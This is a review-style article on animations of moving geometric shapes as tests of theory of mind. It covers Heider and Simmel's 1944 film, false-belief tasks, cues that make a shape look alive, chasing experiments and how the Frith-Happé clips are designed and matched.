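# Animated geometric shapes as a test of theory of mind in humans and artificial agents

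## The 1944 film and the idea of a test

Psychologists use short animations of plain geometric shapes to study how people make sense of behaviour. The shapes have no faces, voices or limbs and only move about the screen, but most viewers describe them as characters, saying, for instance, that one triangle is chasing another or coaxing it out of a box. Since about 2000, researchers have also used such films to test theory of mind, the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to explain or predict behaviour. Some have given the same kind of test to artificial systems, including vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text.

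The method goes back to a film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, two psychologists at Smith College in Massachusetts. Earlier experiments had mostly tested whether people could name the correct emotion from a face or a gesture. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed viewers a situation without faces. They wanted to know which features of a movement lead a viewer to which interpretation, not whether the interpretation was correct.

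### What happens in the film

The film lasts about two and a half minutes and shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc. The only other object is a rectangle, which Heider and Simmel called the house, and part of its wall opens and closes like a door. They cut the figures from cardboard, laid them on a translucent glass plate under a lamp, and photographed them in a mirror below, moving each figure a short distance between exposures.

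Heider and Simmel divided the action into twelve scenes. The large triangle moves to the house, opens the door, goes in and closes it (scene 1). The small triangle and the disc appear and move around near the door (2). The large triangle comes out toward the small one (3). The two triangles hit each other, the large one more often, until the small one stands motionless against the wall. Meanwhile, the disc moves into the house (4). The large triangle also goes in and shuts the door (5). Inside, it rushes at the disc several times, and each time the disc moves to another corner before they touch. The small triangle, meanwhile, moves along the outside of the house toward the door (6). The small triangle opens the door, the disc comes out, and the two close it again (7).

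The large triangle moves about inside without getting the door open, while the other two circle around each other outside and touch several times (8). The large triangle then opens the door and comes out (9). All three go twice around the house, with the large triangle behind the other two (10). The small triangle and the disc leave the picture (11), and the large triangle hits the walls until they break (12).

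Words like "rushes at" already go beyond the geometry. Heider and Simmel acknowledged that they too used a few "anthropomorphic" words, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow.

### Three groups of viewers

Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women. They asked the 34 women in the first group to "write down what happened in the picture." One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The other 33 described the shapes as living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 women told a connected story. In a typical story, a man arrives to meet a girl, finds her with another man, and fights him. All 33 accounts had the triangles fighting in scene 4, the large triangle trying to get out of the house in scene 8, and the large triangle chasing the other two shapes in scene 10.

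Heider and Simmel told the second group, of 36 viewers, to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. They then asked ten questions, such as what kind of person the large triangle was and why the circle went into the house. Thirty-five viewers described the large triangle with words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and 33 said that the circle entered the house for protection or out of fear. They agreed less on the reason for the fight. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, and 11 attributed the fight to the large triangle's bullying character. One viewer saw an angry mother punishing two children for coming home late.

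The 44 people in the third group watched the film backwards. They were also told to see the shapes as persons, and they answered only four of the questions. All but two did see persons, but their stories had much less in common. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner and the disc has come to kill him. In another, a husband and wife argue over a child who will not come out of a room.

Running the film backwards systematically changed some interpretations. When one triangle hits another, viewers use the order of events to tell which one did the hitting, so in reverse the victim becomes the attacker. A triangle that pushes the door shut in the forward film pulls it open in the reversed one, but viewers still credit the triangle with the action, because it moves on its own elsewhere in the film and the door never does. The procession around the house, where the large triangle is in front when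 the film is reversed, was the most open to interpretation. Four viewers said the small pair were chasing the large triangle, and five said it was leading them; two of those five explained that it was showing them a house it hoped to rent or sell. Viewers who saw a chase tended to regard the large triangle as timid or guilty, while those who saw it leading mostly regarded it as dominant or enterprising.

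Popular accounts tend to combine the three groups. Gottschall (2021), in *Our storytelling nature*, writes that the researchers simply asked 114 people to describe the film, and that 97 per cent saw a story. But 80 of the 114 were instructed to see persons, so their answers are weak evidence that people do this unprompted. The evidence for that comes from the first group, in which 33 of 34 viewers (also 97 per cent) described living beings, though far fewer told a connected story.

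Responses from 34 students at one women's college to one film are a narrow base of evidence, but later work has widened it. Ratajska, Brown and Chabris (2020), in *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, made 32 new coloured videos with a variety of social plots and showed them to 66 people. Torabian and Grossman (2023), in *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of the field, take those videos as evidence that simple shapes can convey plots other than conflict in 13 to 23 seconds.

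### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The phrase "theory of mind" came 34 years after Heider and Simmel's film, from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) work with a chimpanzee named Sarah. They showed her videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials in the first test. Premack and Woodruff proposed that she did this by imputing a purpose to the person, and they defined having a theory of mind as imputing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because supposing they exist lets one predict what others will do.

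Psychologists soon used "theory of mind" for an ability that people have to varying degrees. "Mentalizing" often means the same thing, though it is useful to keep that word for attributing a mental state on a given occasion. The vocabulary is still unsettled. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) polled a panel of experts and recommended "mentalizing" as the name of the ability, a definition that 90 per cent accepted. They proposed reserving "theory of mind" for the everyday psychological knowledge that people draw on when they mentalize. François Quesque explained in The Transmitter's *The case for redefining 'theory of mind'* that a person either has a theory or lacks one, whereas tests give a range of scores. Most of the research on moving shapes predates this proposal and uses "theory of mind" for the ability.

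The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. Children hear a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The children are then asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. A child who says "in the cupboard" is predicting Maxi's action from what Maxi believes, since the chocolate is no longer there. The belief has to be false because, if nobody had moved the chocolate, a child could answer correctly just by saying where it was, without considering what Maxi believed.

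*Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used a version with two dolls, Sally and Anne, and added two control questions, which asked where the marble really was and where it had been in the beginning. A child who gets those right has followed the story and remembered it, so a wrong answer about where Sally will look suggests a different difficulty. Of 27 typically developing children with an average age of about four and a half, 23 passed. Younger children mostly fail, consistently naming the place where the object really is. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 178 studies and found that children go from below chance to above chance over the preschool years, across different countries and versions of the task.

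### Why researchers turned to shapes

Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer (2014) complain that the standard task suits only a narrow range of ages, since nearly everyone passes it by the age of six and it cannot tell older people apart. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, point out that although people from middle childhood onwards tend to pass tests of the basic concepts, adults still seem to differ greatly in social skill, as anyone who thinks about their own colleagues will notice.

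The false-belief task also requires much more than theory of mind. Bloom and German (2000) observe that the child has to follow two characters through a narrative, work out what one of them could not have seen, and remember both where the object was and where it is now. Harder stories add to these demands. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* describes the Strange Stories task, in which a person listens to a story containing, for example, a white lie or an ironic remark, and then explains aloud why the character said it. Someone might do badly on this task because they have trouble with spoken language.

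Silent shapes seemed to avoid both problems, because they have no dialogue to follow and their plot can be subtle enough to challenge an adult. According to *Two Sides of Theory of Mind*, at the turn of the century Ami Klin developed the 1944 approach into a measure called the Social Attribution Task, and other researchers made clips of two interacting triangles, now known as the Frith-Happé animations. Researchers still choose the triangles because they can challenge adults. The pilot study *A narrative sequencing and mentalizing training for adults with autism* included them because some autistic adults pass certain false-belief tasks.

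However, the gain is smaller than it looks. The film requires no language, but viewers in that study, as in the 1944 one, had to describe what they had seen in their own words.

### Alive, with a goal, with a mind

Saying that a viewer "saw the shapes as characters" can mean several things. Three viewers might describe the moment in scene 4 when the disc moves into the house while the triangles are hitting each other. The first says, "The circle is moving around by itself and goes inside." This viewer reports perceived animacy, the impression that a moving object is alive or moves by itself. The second says, "The circle goes inside to get away from the fight," which gives the movement a goal. The third says, "The circle thinks the big triangle won't come in after it." This viewer attributes a belief to the disc, and the belief is false because the large triangle enters in the next scene.

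Ramsey and Hamilton (2010) note that a viewer can perceive something as animate without grasping its goal or intention. The step from goal to belief is harder to identify. Torabian and Grossman, following the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, distinguish a "teleological" reading, in which an agent takes the most efficient route to its goal given the obstacles in its way, from a "mentalistic" one, which adds unobservable beliefs and desires. On this view, a viewer could understand the disc's escape just from where the fight and the shelter are. Other researchers count the goal reading as mentalistic too. A viewer's wording does not settle which reading they made, because "it wants to get away" may express a thought about a mind or may just be the natural way to describe a purposeful movement. Heider and Simmel thought viewers perceived purposeful movement and the desire behind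 it together, so that seeing the large triangle chase the disc seems already to involve seeing that the triangle wants to catch it.

Torabian and Grossman quote a three-year-old girl's description of a similar film, from a study by Berry and Springer. She says that "the daddy" chases "the little one" around the house, fails to catch him, gets mad and breaks the house. Her description includes a goal and an emotion, but she doesn't mention what anyone believes. A child of that age would probably fail the Maxi task.

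In the famous result from the first group, 33 of 34 viewers described the shapes as living beings. All 33 also described goals, saying that the large triangle was trying to get out of the house. Of the 14 viewers who explained why the disc went in, 11 said it was hiding or running for shelter. Heider and Simmel don't report how many viewers attributed beliefs to the shapes. The second group's answers are full of motives, but these viewers were asked for motives, in questions such as "Why did the circle go into the house?"

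### Seeing minds and being right about them

In 1978, Premack and Woodruff distinguished how readily someone attributes mental states from how accurately they do it. They asked only whether a chimpanzee imputes mental states at all, and left for later the question of whether it does so on the right occasions. A person who sees a love story in every pair of drifting dots attributes mental states readily but may do so inaccurately, while a more cautious viewer might attribute few and be right each time.

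The false-belief task measures accuracy, because the story establishes where Maxi thinks his chocolate is. Apperly and colleagues argue that even this depends on shared assumptions, for instance that Maxi does not know of any habit his mother has of moving food. The 1944 experiments measured how viewers tended to interpret the film and how far they agreed with one another. When the large triangle cornered the disc inside the house, 27 of the 36 viewers in the second group described pursuit or attack, and three said it was trying to kiss the disc or make love to it. Heider and Simmel marked neither answer as wrong. Gottschall reports from Heider's 1983 autobiography that Heider had a rough story in mind, in which the small triangle and the disc were lovers or friends and the large triangle was a bully who intruded on them. Heider and Simmel did not mention this story in the 1944 paper or score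 answers against it.

A weak tendency is also hard to establish from a description. The one viewer in the first group who described the film in geometric terms wrote of rectangles, openings and circular motion until her last sentence, where she called the large triangle "he" and said he broke through the sides of the rectangle after "finding no opening". Heider and Simmel printed the pronoun with a "(sic!)". She may well have seen the same angry character as everyone else and taken the instruction to mean that she should leave him out.

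## Which movements make a shape look alive

The viewer who inadvertently called the large triangle "he" presumably saw it at least as something that moves by itself. This is called perceived animacy, and psychologists have mostly studied it with displays far simpler than Heider and Simmel's, often a single dot on an empty screen. In such a display they can change one feature of an object's kinematics (the measurable properties of its movement, such as speed, direction and distance from another shape) and test whether the object still looks alive.

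### Pushed, set off or running away

The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte, whose book on the subject appeared in 1946, studied a related impression, perceived causality. In his "launching" display, square A moves up to a stationary square B and touches it, and B moves off. Viewers see A knock B away, and nothing in the display has to look alive for this to happen. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, a 2023 review by Parovel, describes the conditions for this impression as narrow. If B starts moving more than about 140 milliseconds after the contact, viewers no longer see A as the cause.

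Small changes to the same display make B look alive. When B leaves about twice as fast as A arrived, viewers see A trigger B's movement instead of pushing it, and some see B move under its own power. In 1968 Gaetano Kanizsa and Giovanni Vicario made B much faster than A and had it start before A reached it. Viewers said, unprompted, that B was running away from A, to avoid it or out of fear.

Depending on the timing and speed of two moving squares, A and B, a viewer may report that A made B move (perceived causality), that B moved by itself (perceived animacy), or that B was afraid of A (mentalizing). Viewers can also perceive animacy alone, without seeing a collision or having any idea of what the shape wants. Michotte showed people a rectangle that stretched and contracted as it advanced, like a caterpillar, and they spontaneously described an animal crawling.

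### The cues

The cue researchers mention most is self-started motion, in which an object at rest begins to move although nothing has touched it. Parovel, citing work by Di Giorgio and colleagues, reports that newborns prefer to look at such an object, but only if they see it start moving. The preference disappears when the object is already moving as it comes into view from behind a screen. Newly hatched chicks are also sensitive to self-produced motion.

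One explanation is that viewers notice when an object seems to have more energy than an inanimate thing could. Torabian and Grossman trace this idea to Judith Stewart, who proposed in the 1980s that motion looks animate when it breaks Newton's laws. The way people perceive bouncing discs fits this proposal well. A passive ball leaves the ground no faster than it hit it, so the ratio of the two speeds, called the coefficient of restitution, is at most one. When a simulated disc clearly gains energy over several bounces, viewers see it as a creature jumping instead of a ball bouncing.

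Other results are harder to explain this way. Szego and Rutherford found that a dot crossing the screen at a constant speed looks more animate if it is relatively fast, even when the difference in speed is an illusion. But by Newton's first law, an object left alone can keep moving in a straight line at a constant speed. Szego and Rutherford suggest that viewers assume a surface with friction, on which only something self-propelled could keep going. They also found that people judge rising dots to be animate more often than dots falling at the same speed. If viewers are applying physics, they are assuming the friction and gravity that affect everyday objects.

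The second cue is a change of speed or direction without contact, which Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman isolated in experiments published in 2000. A single object moved in a straight line across a featureless background, changed speed and direction once, and kept moving. Viewers had to imagine that they were looking at particles under a microscope and rate each one from 1 (definitely not alive) to 7 (definitely alive). Ratings rose with the size of the speed change and with the sharpness of the turn. A later study, *motion context and animacy*, replicated both effects with displays that lasted only 750 milliseconds. The microscope story suggested that the objects might be alive, but it was the same for every object, so it can't explain why sharper turns got higher ratings. However, the ratings don't show whether an object looked alive or whether viewers merely judged it the most likely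 to be alive.

The same experiments tested whether a shape looks more animate when its axis lines up with its path. A short line that rotates to point in its new direction looks more animate than one that changes course but keeps its old orientation. A circle, which has no front, also gets lower ratings than a shape that visibly rotates. Animals mostly face the way they are going. Chicks with no visual experience prefer objects that move along their long axis, which is some evidence that sensitivity to this alignment does not have to be learned.

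The last cue is response at a distance, as when Kanizsa and Vicario's square left before it was hit. The other object does not have to move. In *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, Tremoulet and Feldman (2006) added a stationary dot to the display and varied its position. Ratings of the moving object went up for some positions, such as when the dot lay on the object's path, apparently because the object then seemed to be reacting to it. Movement toward a goal has a similar effect. John Opfer showed children and adults unfamiliar blobs moving on similar paths, and they identified the blobs as living things if the movement was directed at a goal.

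### How people detect a chase

Most of these results are ratings, and Parovel points out that ratings mix what people see with what they work out afterwards. Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl therefore used a task with right and wrong answers. In their 2009 experiments, several identical objects moved about the screen, and participants had to judge whether one of them (the "wolf") was chasing another (the "sheep").

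The experimenters controlled how direct the chase was by varying what they called chasing subtlety, the largest angle by which the wolf's heading may deviate from a straight line to the sheep. At a subtlety of zero, the wolf always heads directly for the sheep. At 30 degrees, it may head anywhere within 30 degrees to either side of that line, but its position is still closely tied to the sheep's. A wolf that was off course by an angle θ would approach a motionless sheep at cos θ times its own speed, which is 87 per cent of that speed at 30 degrees and half of it at 60, so even a wolf with a subtlety of 60 degrees would always be getting closer.

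Viewers were good at detecting one shape (the "wolf") chasing another (the "sheep") when it headed directly for its target. When the wolf could veer more than about 30 degrees off a direct course, they could not find it, although it was still pursuing the sheep effectively. If viewers were only registering that one shape tended to end up near the other, detection would have declined in step with the statistical relation between the two paths, but it did not. They seem to need a pursuer that heads more or less straight for its target.

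Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl then showed that people also see a chase where none exists. In their 2010 "wolfpack" displays, participants moved a cursor around a screen full of randomly moving chevrons (small arrowheads). The chevrons looked like a pack hunting the cursor when they all kept pointing at it. This impression disappeared when they all pointed 90 degrees away from it, even though they moved in the same way.

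In one experiment, participants had to steer their cursor clear of the chevrons and of a "wolf", a red object that was actually chasing them. They did best when the chevrons pointed at right angles to their cursor, significantly worse when the chevrons pointed at the wolf, and worse still when the chevrons pointed at the cursor. In *Perceiving Agency*, a philosophical paper on what people perceive when something looks alive, Westfall considers this the most telling result of the series. The chevrons moved at random, so the way they pointed didn't predict where they would go next. Participants evidently couldn't ignore where the chevrons pointed, even though they would have done better if they had.

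### Seeing or judging

According to Yale Scientific, Scholl came to this research by wondering which parts of his experience were seeing and which were thinking. Researchers are divided over whether the visual system itself marks some objects as alive, much as it marks some as red, or whether people see only shapes and movements and then infer, perhaps very quickly, that the objects are alive.

Westfall argues that people see animacy, because it has the effects one expects of something seen. One is that people detect it quickly. When two photographs appear side by side, people can reliably look at the one containing an animal within about 120 milliseconds. In another laboratory's experiment, people took between 160 and 200 milliseconds to look at a diamond of a given colour, and nobody doubts that people see colour. The vision scientist Nikolaus Troje has found that even scrambled figures,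 made of dots that move like the joints of a walking person or animal, look animate in exposures as short as 200 milliseconds.

Animacy also attracts attention. Jay Pratt and colleagues had people watch four objects that bumped into each other and the walls in predictable ways, until one changed direction without hitting anything. People were then quicker to notice when that object disappeared than when any of the others did. These displays are closer to the films of triangles than the animal photographs are, but an unexplained turn might attract attention just because it is unexpected, whether or not the object looks alive. Westfall concedes that each experiment has an alternative explanation of this kind, and bases the case on the number of different methods that support the same conclusion.

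A subtler objection is that the effects are visual but have nothing to do with life. In the wolfpack displays, the visual system might be registering only that many things are pointing at one spot. Westfall credits this suggestion to the psychologist Chaz Firestone and replies that a visual system would have no reason to track such an odd assortment of patterns unless they were signs of an agent. The reply assumes that mental representations are about whatever is useful for the organism to track, and Westfall admits that it will not persuade readers who hold a different theory of representation.

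Firestone has since produced some of the best evidence for the other side. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, used generative AI to make pictures that look like an animate thing one way up and an inanimate object when turned, so both versions contain the same pixels. In two of the seven experiments, people saw five objects and, after a pause, had to spot which one had changed. Their performance depended on whether the object had changed between animate and inanimate, and low-level differences between the images could not explain the effect. These results make it more plausible that vision represents animacy as such, but they don't establish that it does so for a dot or a chevron, because the pictures were static and showed recognisable things.

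The brain evidence has a similar gap, because the studies Westfall cites mostly used pictures. They found that the ventral temporal cortex, which sorts objects into visual categories, separates animate from inanimate ones. *Perceiving animacy purely from visual motion cues involves intraparietal sulcus* (2019) used a single moving dot and found no effect of perceived animacy in that region. Activity changed with perceived animacy in only one area, in the right parietal lobe. The researchers suggest that this area may be accumulating evidence about whether the dot is alive, which sounds more like making a judgment than like seeing a color.

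On the other side of the dispute, there is evidence that people have to search a display for a chase, although they notice a red dot among green ones immediately. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* compared the search for a chasing pair with the search for two objects of the same colour. People took longer in both tasks when there were more objects, but each extra object added twice as much time to the search for a chase. People evidently have to check the display group by group. This rules out the idea that the visual system detects every chase on the screen at once. It doesn't show that people infer the chase, because they had to search for the matching colours too.

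The impression that a single moving dot is alive depends partly on attention. In *Parametric animacy percept evoked by a single moving dot mimicking natural stimuli* (2013), Schultz and Bülthoff gave people a second task to do while they judged whether a dot was alive. The impression grew weaker but did not go away.

Context also affects whether a shape looks alive. In two further experiments, Tremoulet and Feldman put a small rectangle, or "paddle", where the moving object would run into it. Participants rated the object as less animate when the collision seemed to explain its movement, whether the paddle was stationary or moving. People's knowledge of animals also influences the impression. Thurman and Lu (2013) found that ratings of scrambled walking figures depend partly on how well the dots fit the typical layout of an animal's body.

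There is less evidence about whether instructions change what viewers see. The 1944 experiments can't settle this, since nearly all the viewers saw living beings even without being told to. Westfall reports that the chevrons keep looking like a pack even when one tries to see them as lifeless. This is one person's experience, but this kind of observation matters most here. If being told that the dots were lifeless made them look lifeless, that would be much stronger evidence for judgment than any effect of the paddle, which the visual system could take into account because it is on the screen.

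Together, the experiments are good evidence that vision contributes to the impression that a shape is alive, at least for direct pursuit and for shapes that point at a target. The evidence from ratings is much weaker, because people have time to think about what they have seen before they answer.

### Wind, coincidence and walls

A plastic bag in a strong wind starts, stops, speeds up and turns without anything visible touching it. These movements match the listed cues, but as Westfall notes, the bag usually does not look alive. Unpredictability does not explain why living things look alive and the bag does not, because the bag's path is very unpredictable, while a dog that runs to the door whenever the bell rings is easy to predict and still looks alive. Outdoors, a viewer can also see the trees bending and other litter blowing the same way. A dot that followed the bag's path across an empty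 screen would lack these surroundings and might well look alive.

Perceived animacy is a viewer's impression that something is alive, and a lifeless object can produce it. Viewers sometimes mistake a blown leaf for a small animal until they realise that the wind moved it. In laboratory studies, the objects are always lifeless shapes on a screen.

When two dots drift at random, one may head straight for the other for a few seconds. A viewer who sees a chase has not misread the display, because a deliberate chase lasting those few seconds would look exactly the same. A longer clip would help, since a real pursuer turns whenever its target turns. Even then, the viewer would know only that one shape responds to the other. The shape behind may be hunting the one in front, or the one in front may be leading it, as some viewers of Heider and Simmel's 1944 film thought when it was shown in reverse.

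In the third case, the path stays the same and only the surroundings change. *Motion context and animacy* reports an experiment in which viewers saw a dot change velocity once, with or without a stationary rectangle on the screen. When the rectangle was just where the dot turned, viewers tended not to see the turn as an intentional, animate movement. This was equally true whether or not the dot left in the direction Newton's laws predict for a bounce. Apparently viewers don't calculate the rebound, and seeing contact is enough for them to attribute the turn to a collision.

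A shape's detour looks like a sensible way of getting somewhere if there is an obstacle to avoid, but odd otherwise. György Gergely and colleagues showed infants a shape that got past a barrier to reach another shape, and then removed the barrier. In some trials the shape then went straight to its target, and in others it repeated the detour. The infants looked longer at the detour, which suggests that they had expected the shape to take the shortest path.

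A theory of animacy has to account for more than a shape's path. Tang, Xu and colleagues give the example of a dog on a lead trying to chase a cat. The lead keeps pulling it off course, often by more than the limit of about 30 degrees that the chasing experiments seem to set, yet people see at once what the dog is after. Tang and colleagues propose that viewers take such physical constraints into account when inferring animacy. If so, the limit applies to a pursuer with nothing visible holding it back.

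### Animacy without belief

Researchers disagree about whether seeing something as alive already involves attributing a mind to it. Tremoulet and Feldman noticed that the animacy ratings in their study rose and fell with how intentional the object's behavior seemed, and they concluded that seeing animacy may even require attributing "some minimal mental capacity". Westfall holds that people often perceive animacy without attributing any mental state, and that the perception prompts them to start looking for one. The capacity Tremoulet and Feldman describe is only enough for the object to react to a dot or head for it. Neither view requires the viewer to think the object has beliefs.

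Participants in the chasing experiments don't need theory of mind to find the "wolf". They can check which shape keeps heading for another, without considering whether the wolf knows where the "sheep" is. Chicks respond to self-started motion within days of hatching, and few people would take that as evidence of theory of mind.

A viewer of the 1944 film could report the chase around the house from the headings of the three shapes. If a test gave credit for words like "chasing" or "running away", a high score might show only that the viewer is good at detecting pursuit, or sees it readily. People probably differ in this. Bai, Weisman and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the supernatural*, found that the perception of chasing in moving shapes is related to people's spiritual experiences. To find out whether viewers also attribute beliefs, researchers need clips in which one shape deceives or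 persuades another. They also need comparison clips without deception or persuasion, in which the shapes look just as alive, chase each other just as much, and move as similarly as possible.

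## How clips are designed

Most researchers who need clips of this kind use the Frith-Happé animations, which Frances Abell, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith introduced in 2000. Each clip shows a large red triangle and a small blue one on a white background. The set has three kinds of clip, with four clips of each kind.

In a random clip, the triangles drift or bounce around like billiard balls without responding to each other. In a goal-directed clip, they interact physically, for example by chasing, fighting or dancing. In a theory-of-mind clip, one triangle seems to influence the other's mental state. The four scripts for these clips are coaxing, mocking, surprising and seducing. The clips' makers distinguished them from goal-directed clips, which show an interaction but with "no implication that one character was reading the other's 'mind'" (quoted in Schuster, Fraser and colleagues, 2021,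 *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution*).

Most full-length clips last 30 to 45 seconds, but some researchers shorten them. Dureux, Zanini and colleagues (2023) cut theirs to 19.5 seconds for *Gaze patterns and brain activations in humans and marmosets*.

### Subtracting one kind of clip from another

If a region of a person's brain is more active during a coaxing clip than during a blank screen, the activity could come from seeing red and blue, following two moving objects, noticing that they react to each other, or thinking about what one of them wants the other to do. The control clips are meant to rule out the first three explanations.

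Random clips contain the colours and the movement, and goal-directed clips add interaction and goals. Subtracting the response to random clips from the response to goal-directed clips should leave the response to goal-directed interaction. Subtracting the response to goal-directed clips from the response to theory-of-mind clips should leave mentalizing. The same reasoning applies to test scores. If someone describes chases well but coaxing badly, poor eyesight or a small vocabulary is a less likely explanation than if they did badly on everything.

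The brain-scanning study *Movement and Mind* (Castelli, 2000) was an early use of such clips. Six volunteers watched silent animations in which some movement patterns evoked descriptions of mental states and others evoked plain descriptions of action.

The results of a brain-imaging study depend heavily on which clips the researcher subtracts. In *Neuroanatomical correlates of forgiving unintentional harms*, Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017) looked for the brain regions involved in attributing mental states by comparing theory-of-mind clips only with random ones. Dureux and colleagues made the same comparison in their scanner study. This comparison gives a strong signal, but it can't separate mentalizing from seeing that two shapes are interacting, so a region that responds to any chase would also show up.

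Even when goal-directed clips are the control, subtracting viewers' responses to them relies on the assumption that these clips don't prompt mentalizing. That is doubtful, since a viewer may well think that a triangle chasing another wants to catch it. If so, the subtraction also removes some of the mentalizing.

### What designers control, and why

Designers leave out faces, bodies and speech because these can reveal the answer. A smile, for example, shows that a character is friendly, whatever the character is doing. According to *Theory of Mind and Emotional Awareness in Chronic Somatoform Pain Patients*, the advantage of the triangles is that they exclude most of the cues and contexts that complicate real social settings. Researchers can also measure everything that happens in a clip of two rigid triangles on a plain background, because each triangle has only a position and an orientation,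 which makes six numbers per frame.

Designers also control the amount of material, because a longer or busier clip gives viewers more to look at and talk about, which could raise their scores or brain activity whatever the plot. According to *Aberrant functioning of the theory-of-mind network in children and adolescents with autism*, the three kinds of clip were similar in shape, overall speed, changes of orientation and total duration. Patil and colleagues matched their clips on the same features "as closely as possible".

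Ideally, a designer changes one cue at a time, so that any difference in what viewers see must come from that cue. In the "wolfpack" displays, for example, only the direction of the chevrons changed. But a coaxing clip and a chasing clip from the Frith-Happé set differ in their paths, their pauses and the distance between the triangles, as well as in whether one triangle is persuading the other.

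Using several clips of each kind reduces the risk that a difference between, say, coaxing and chasing comes from a quirk of one clip. Four of each is better than one, though still few. Ratajska and colleagues made 32 clips for *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* and coded viewers' written narratives about them for different types of social attribution. The amount of social description varied greatly between clips and between viewers. A researcher who picked four of these clips at random could get a misleading idea of how readily people see social meaning in moving shapes.

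Ratajska and colleagues made the new set partly because many researchers were still using the black-and-white film from 1944, which is mostly about a fight. If most clips in a set show fights, a viewer who says "they're fighting" about every clip will seem perceptive, so a set needs varied plots. Conflict can also give away a clip's category. In the Frith-Happé set, fighting and chasing appear only in goal-directed clips, so a viewer could rule out the theory-of-mind category whenever the triangles fought or chased each other.

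Finally, designers need to pilot each clip with people who don't know the script. A designer who knows that the red triangle is coaxing the blue one will probably see coaxing in the clip, and a pilot shows whether other people see it too. Piloting can also reveal problems with the words used to describe the clips. When Schuster and colleagues asked people to act out "coaxing" with triangles, many found the word hard to understand even after looking it up in a dictionary, and the researchers dropped it. A viewer who had to choose "coaxing" from a list might also fail because they didn't understand the word.

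### Where the matching fails

Clip length is the easiest feature to match, but at least one study matched only the averages. *Neural Correlates of Theory of Mind in Autism Spectrum Disorder, Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* reports average lengths of 39.0 seconds for theory-of-mind clips, 39.5 for goal-directed clips and 39.8 for random clips, with spreads of 2.2, 9.5 and 1.5 seconds respectively. The twelve clips, four of each kind, range from 26 to 48 seconds. The spreads for theory-of-mind and random clips are too small to include either extreme, so the shortest and longest clips must both be goal-directed, and a viewer could identify them by length alone.

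An earlier analysis by Paul Roux and others found that the more mentalistic the script, the less time the triangles spent moving and the closer together they stayed. Schuster and colleagues add that the paths in the three kinds of clip were easy to tell apart in Roux's measurements.

Some studies treat eye movements as a sign of mentalizing. People tend to fix their gaze for longer, and look more at the triangles, when the clip has a theory-of-mind script. *Preserved implicit mentalizing in schizophrenia despite poor explicit performance* (Roux, Smith and colleagues, 2016) reports that low-level features of the shapes' movement accounted for the differences between theory-of-mind and goal-directed clips. The differences between random clips and the other two kinds, a cruder comparison, remained after the researchers allowed for movement. The eye-movement evidence is therefore weakest for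 the comparison between theory-of-mind and goal-directed clips, which is the one that should isolate mentalizing.

If a test only requires viewers to sort clips into the three kinds, they could use these differences to do so without thinking about minds at all. A viewer could answer "random" when the triangles keep moving and stay far apart, "theory of mind" when they often pause close together, and "goal-directed" for anything in between. This rule should do better than guessing because the averages differ in this way.

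Producing the word "mocking" by such a rule is harder, but the movement also contains clues to individual verbs. Schuster and colleagues described the shape of a triangle's path by how often the triangle sped up and slowed down in each full turn. They found nine frequency ranges in which clips of mocking, seducing, surprising, following and fighting differed. Clips of following, for instance, had the most slow, doodle-like movement. Clips of surprising stood out, for unknown reasons, at about five changes of speed per turn, which is the rhythm of tracing a pentagon.

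The researchers then tested how well such features predicted viewers' accuracy. Ten features, including speed, rotation and whether the verb described a mental state, explained 37 per cent of the variation in accuracy among clips held back from the analysis. That is a lot for a test of understanding minds, although most of the variation remains unexplained. The result doesn't show that viewers used these features instead of mentalizing, because even a viewer who thinks hard about the triangles' intentions can only infer them from movement.

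The clips also differ in difficulty. Roux and colleagues compared 29 people with schizophrenia to 29 without it, and even the comparison group described theory-of-mind clips less accurately than random or goal-directed ones. Both groups gave their longest descriptions for theory-of-mind clips. This weakens the subtraction, because someone who is tired or has trouble putting things into words may do worst on the hardest clips and so seem to have a specific problem with mentalizing.

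Dureux and colleagues scanned the brains of ten people and found that theory-of-mind clips produced more activity than random ones in regions that researchers associate with social thinking, but also in the primary visual cortex and in areas that process motion. Some other parts of the visual cortex were more active during random clips. Differences in the movements on screen, in attention or in where people looked could have caused these visual effects. In a separate eye-tracking experiment with eleven people, fixations lasted 433 milliseconds on average for theory-of-mind clips, 280 for goal-directed clips and 308 for random clips. If people look at the clips differently, their visual systems receive different input, even when the clips themselves are well matched.

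### Animators, performers and code

The Frith-Happé clips are animated by hand. This method lets a designer control every pause and turn, and revise a clip until viewers see the intended story, but all the clips then reflect the habits of one person or a small team. Schuster and colleagues point out that such sets typically cover a narrow range of movement. If the designer always animates seduction with slow, curved movements, a test of whether people recognise seduction partly measures whether they associate it with slow curves.

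Another method is to have many people act out words by moving triangles on a touchscreen. Andrew Gordon and Melissa Roemmele built a web tool for this, the Heider-Simmel Interactive Theatre, which lets a person slide and turn a shape with one finger and so perform two characters at once. They and their colleagues used such performances to build the Charade dataset, in which each clip is labelled with the verb the performer was given. The related Triangle-COPA set has 100 short scenes with characters like those in the 1944 film. Each scene comes with a question and two possible interpretations, one more plausible than the other.

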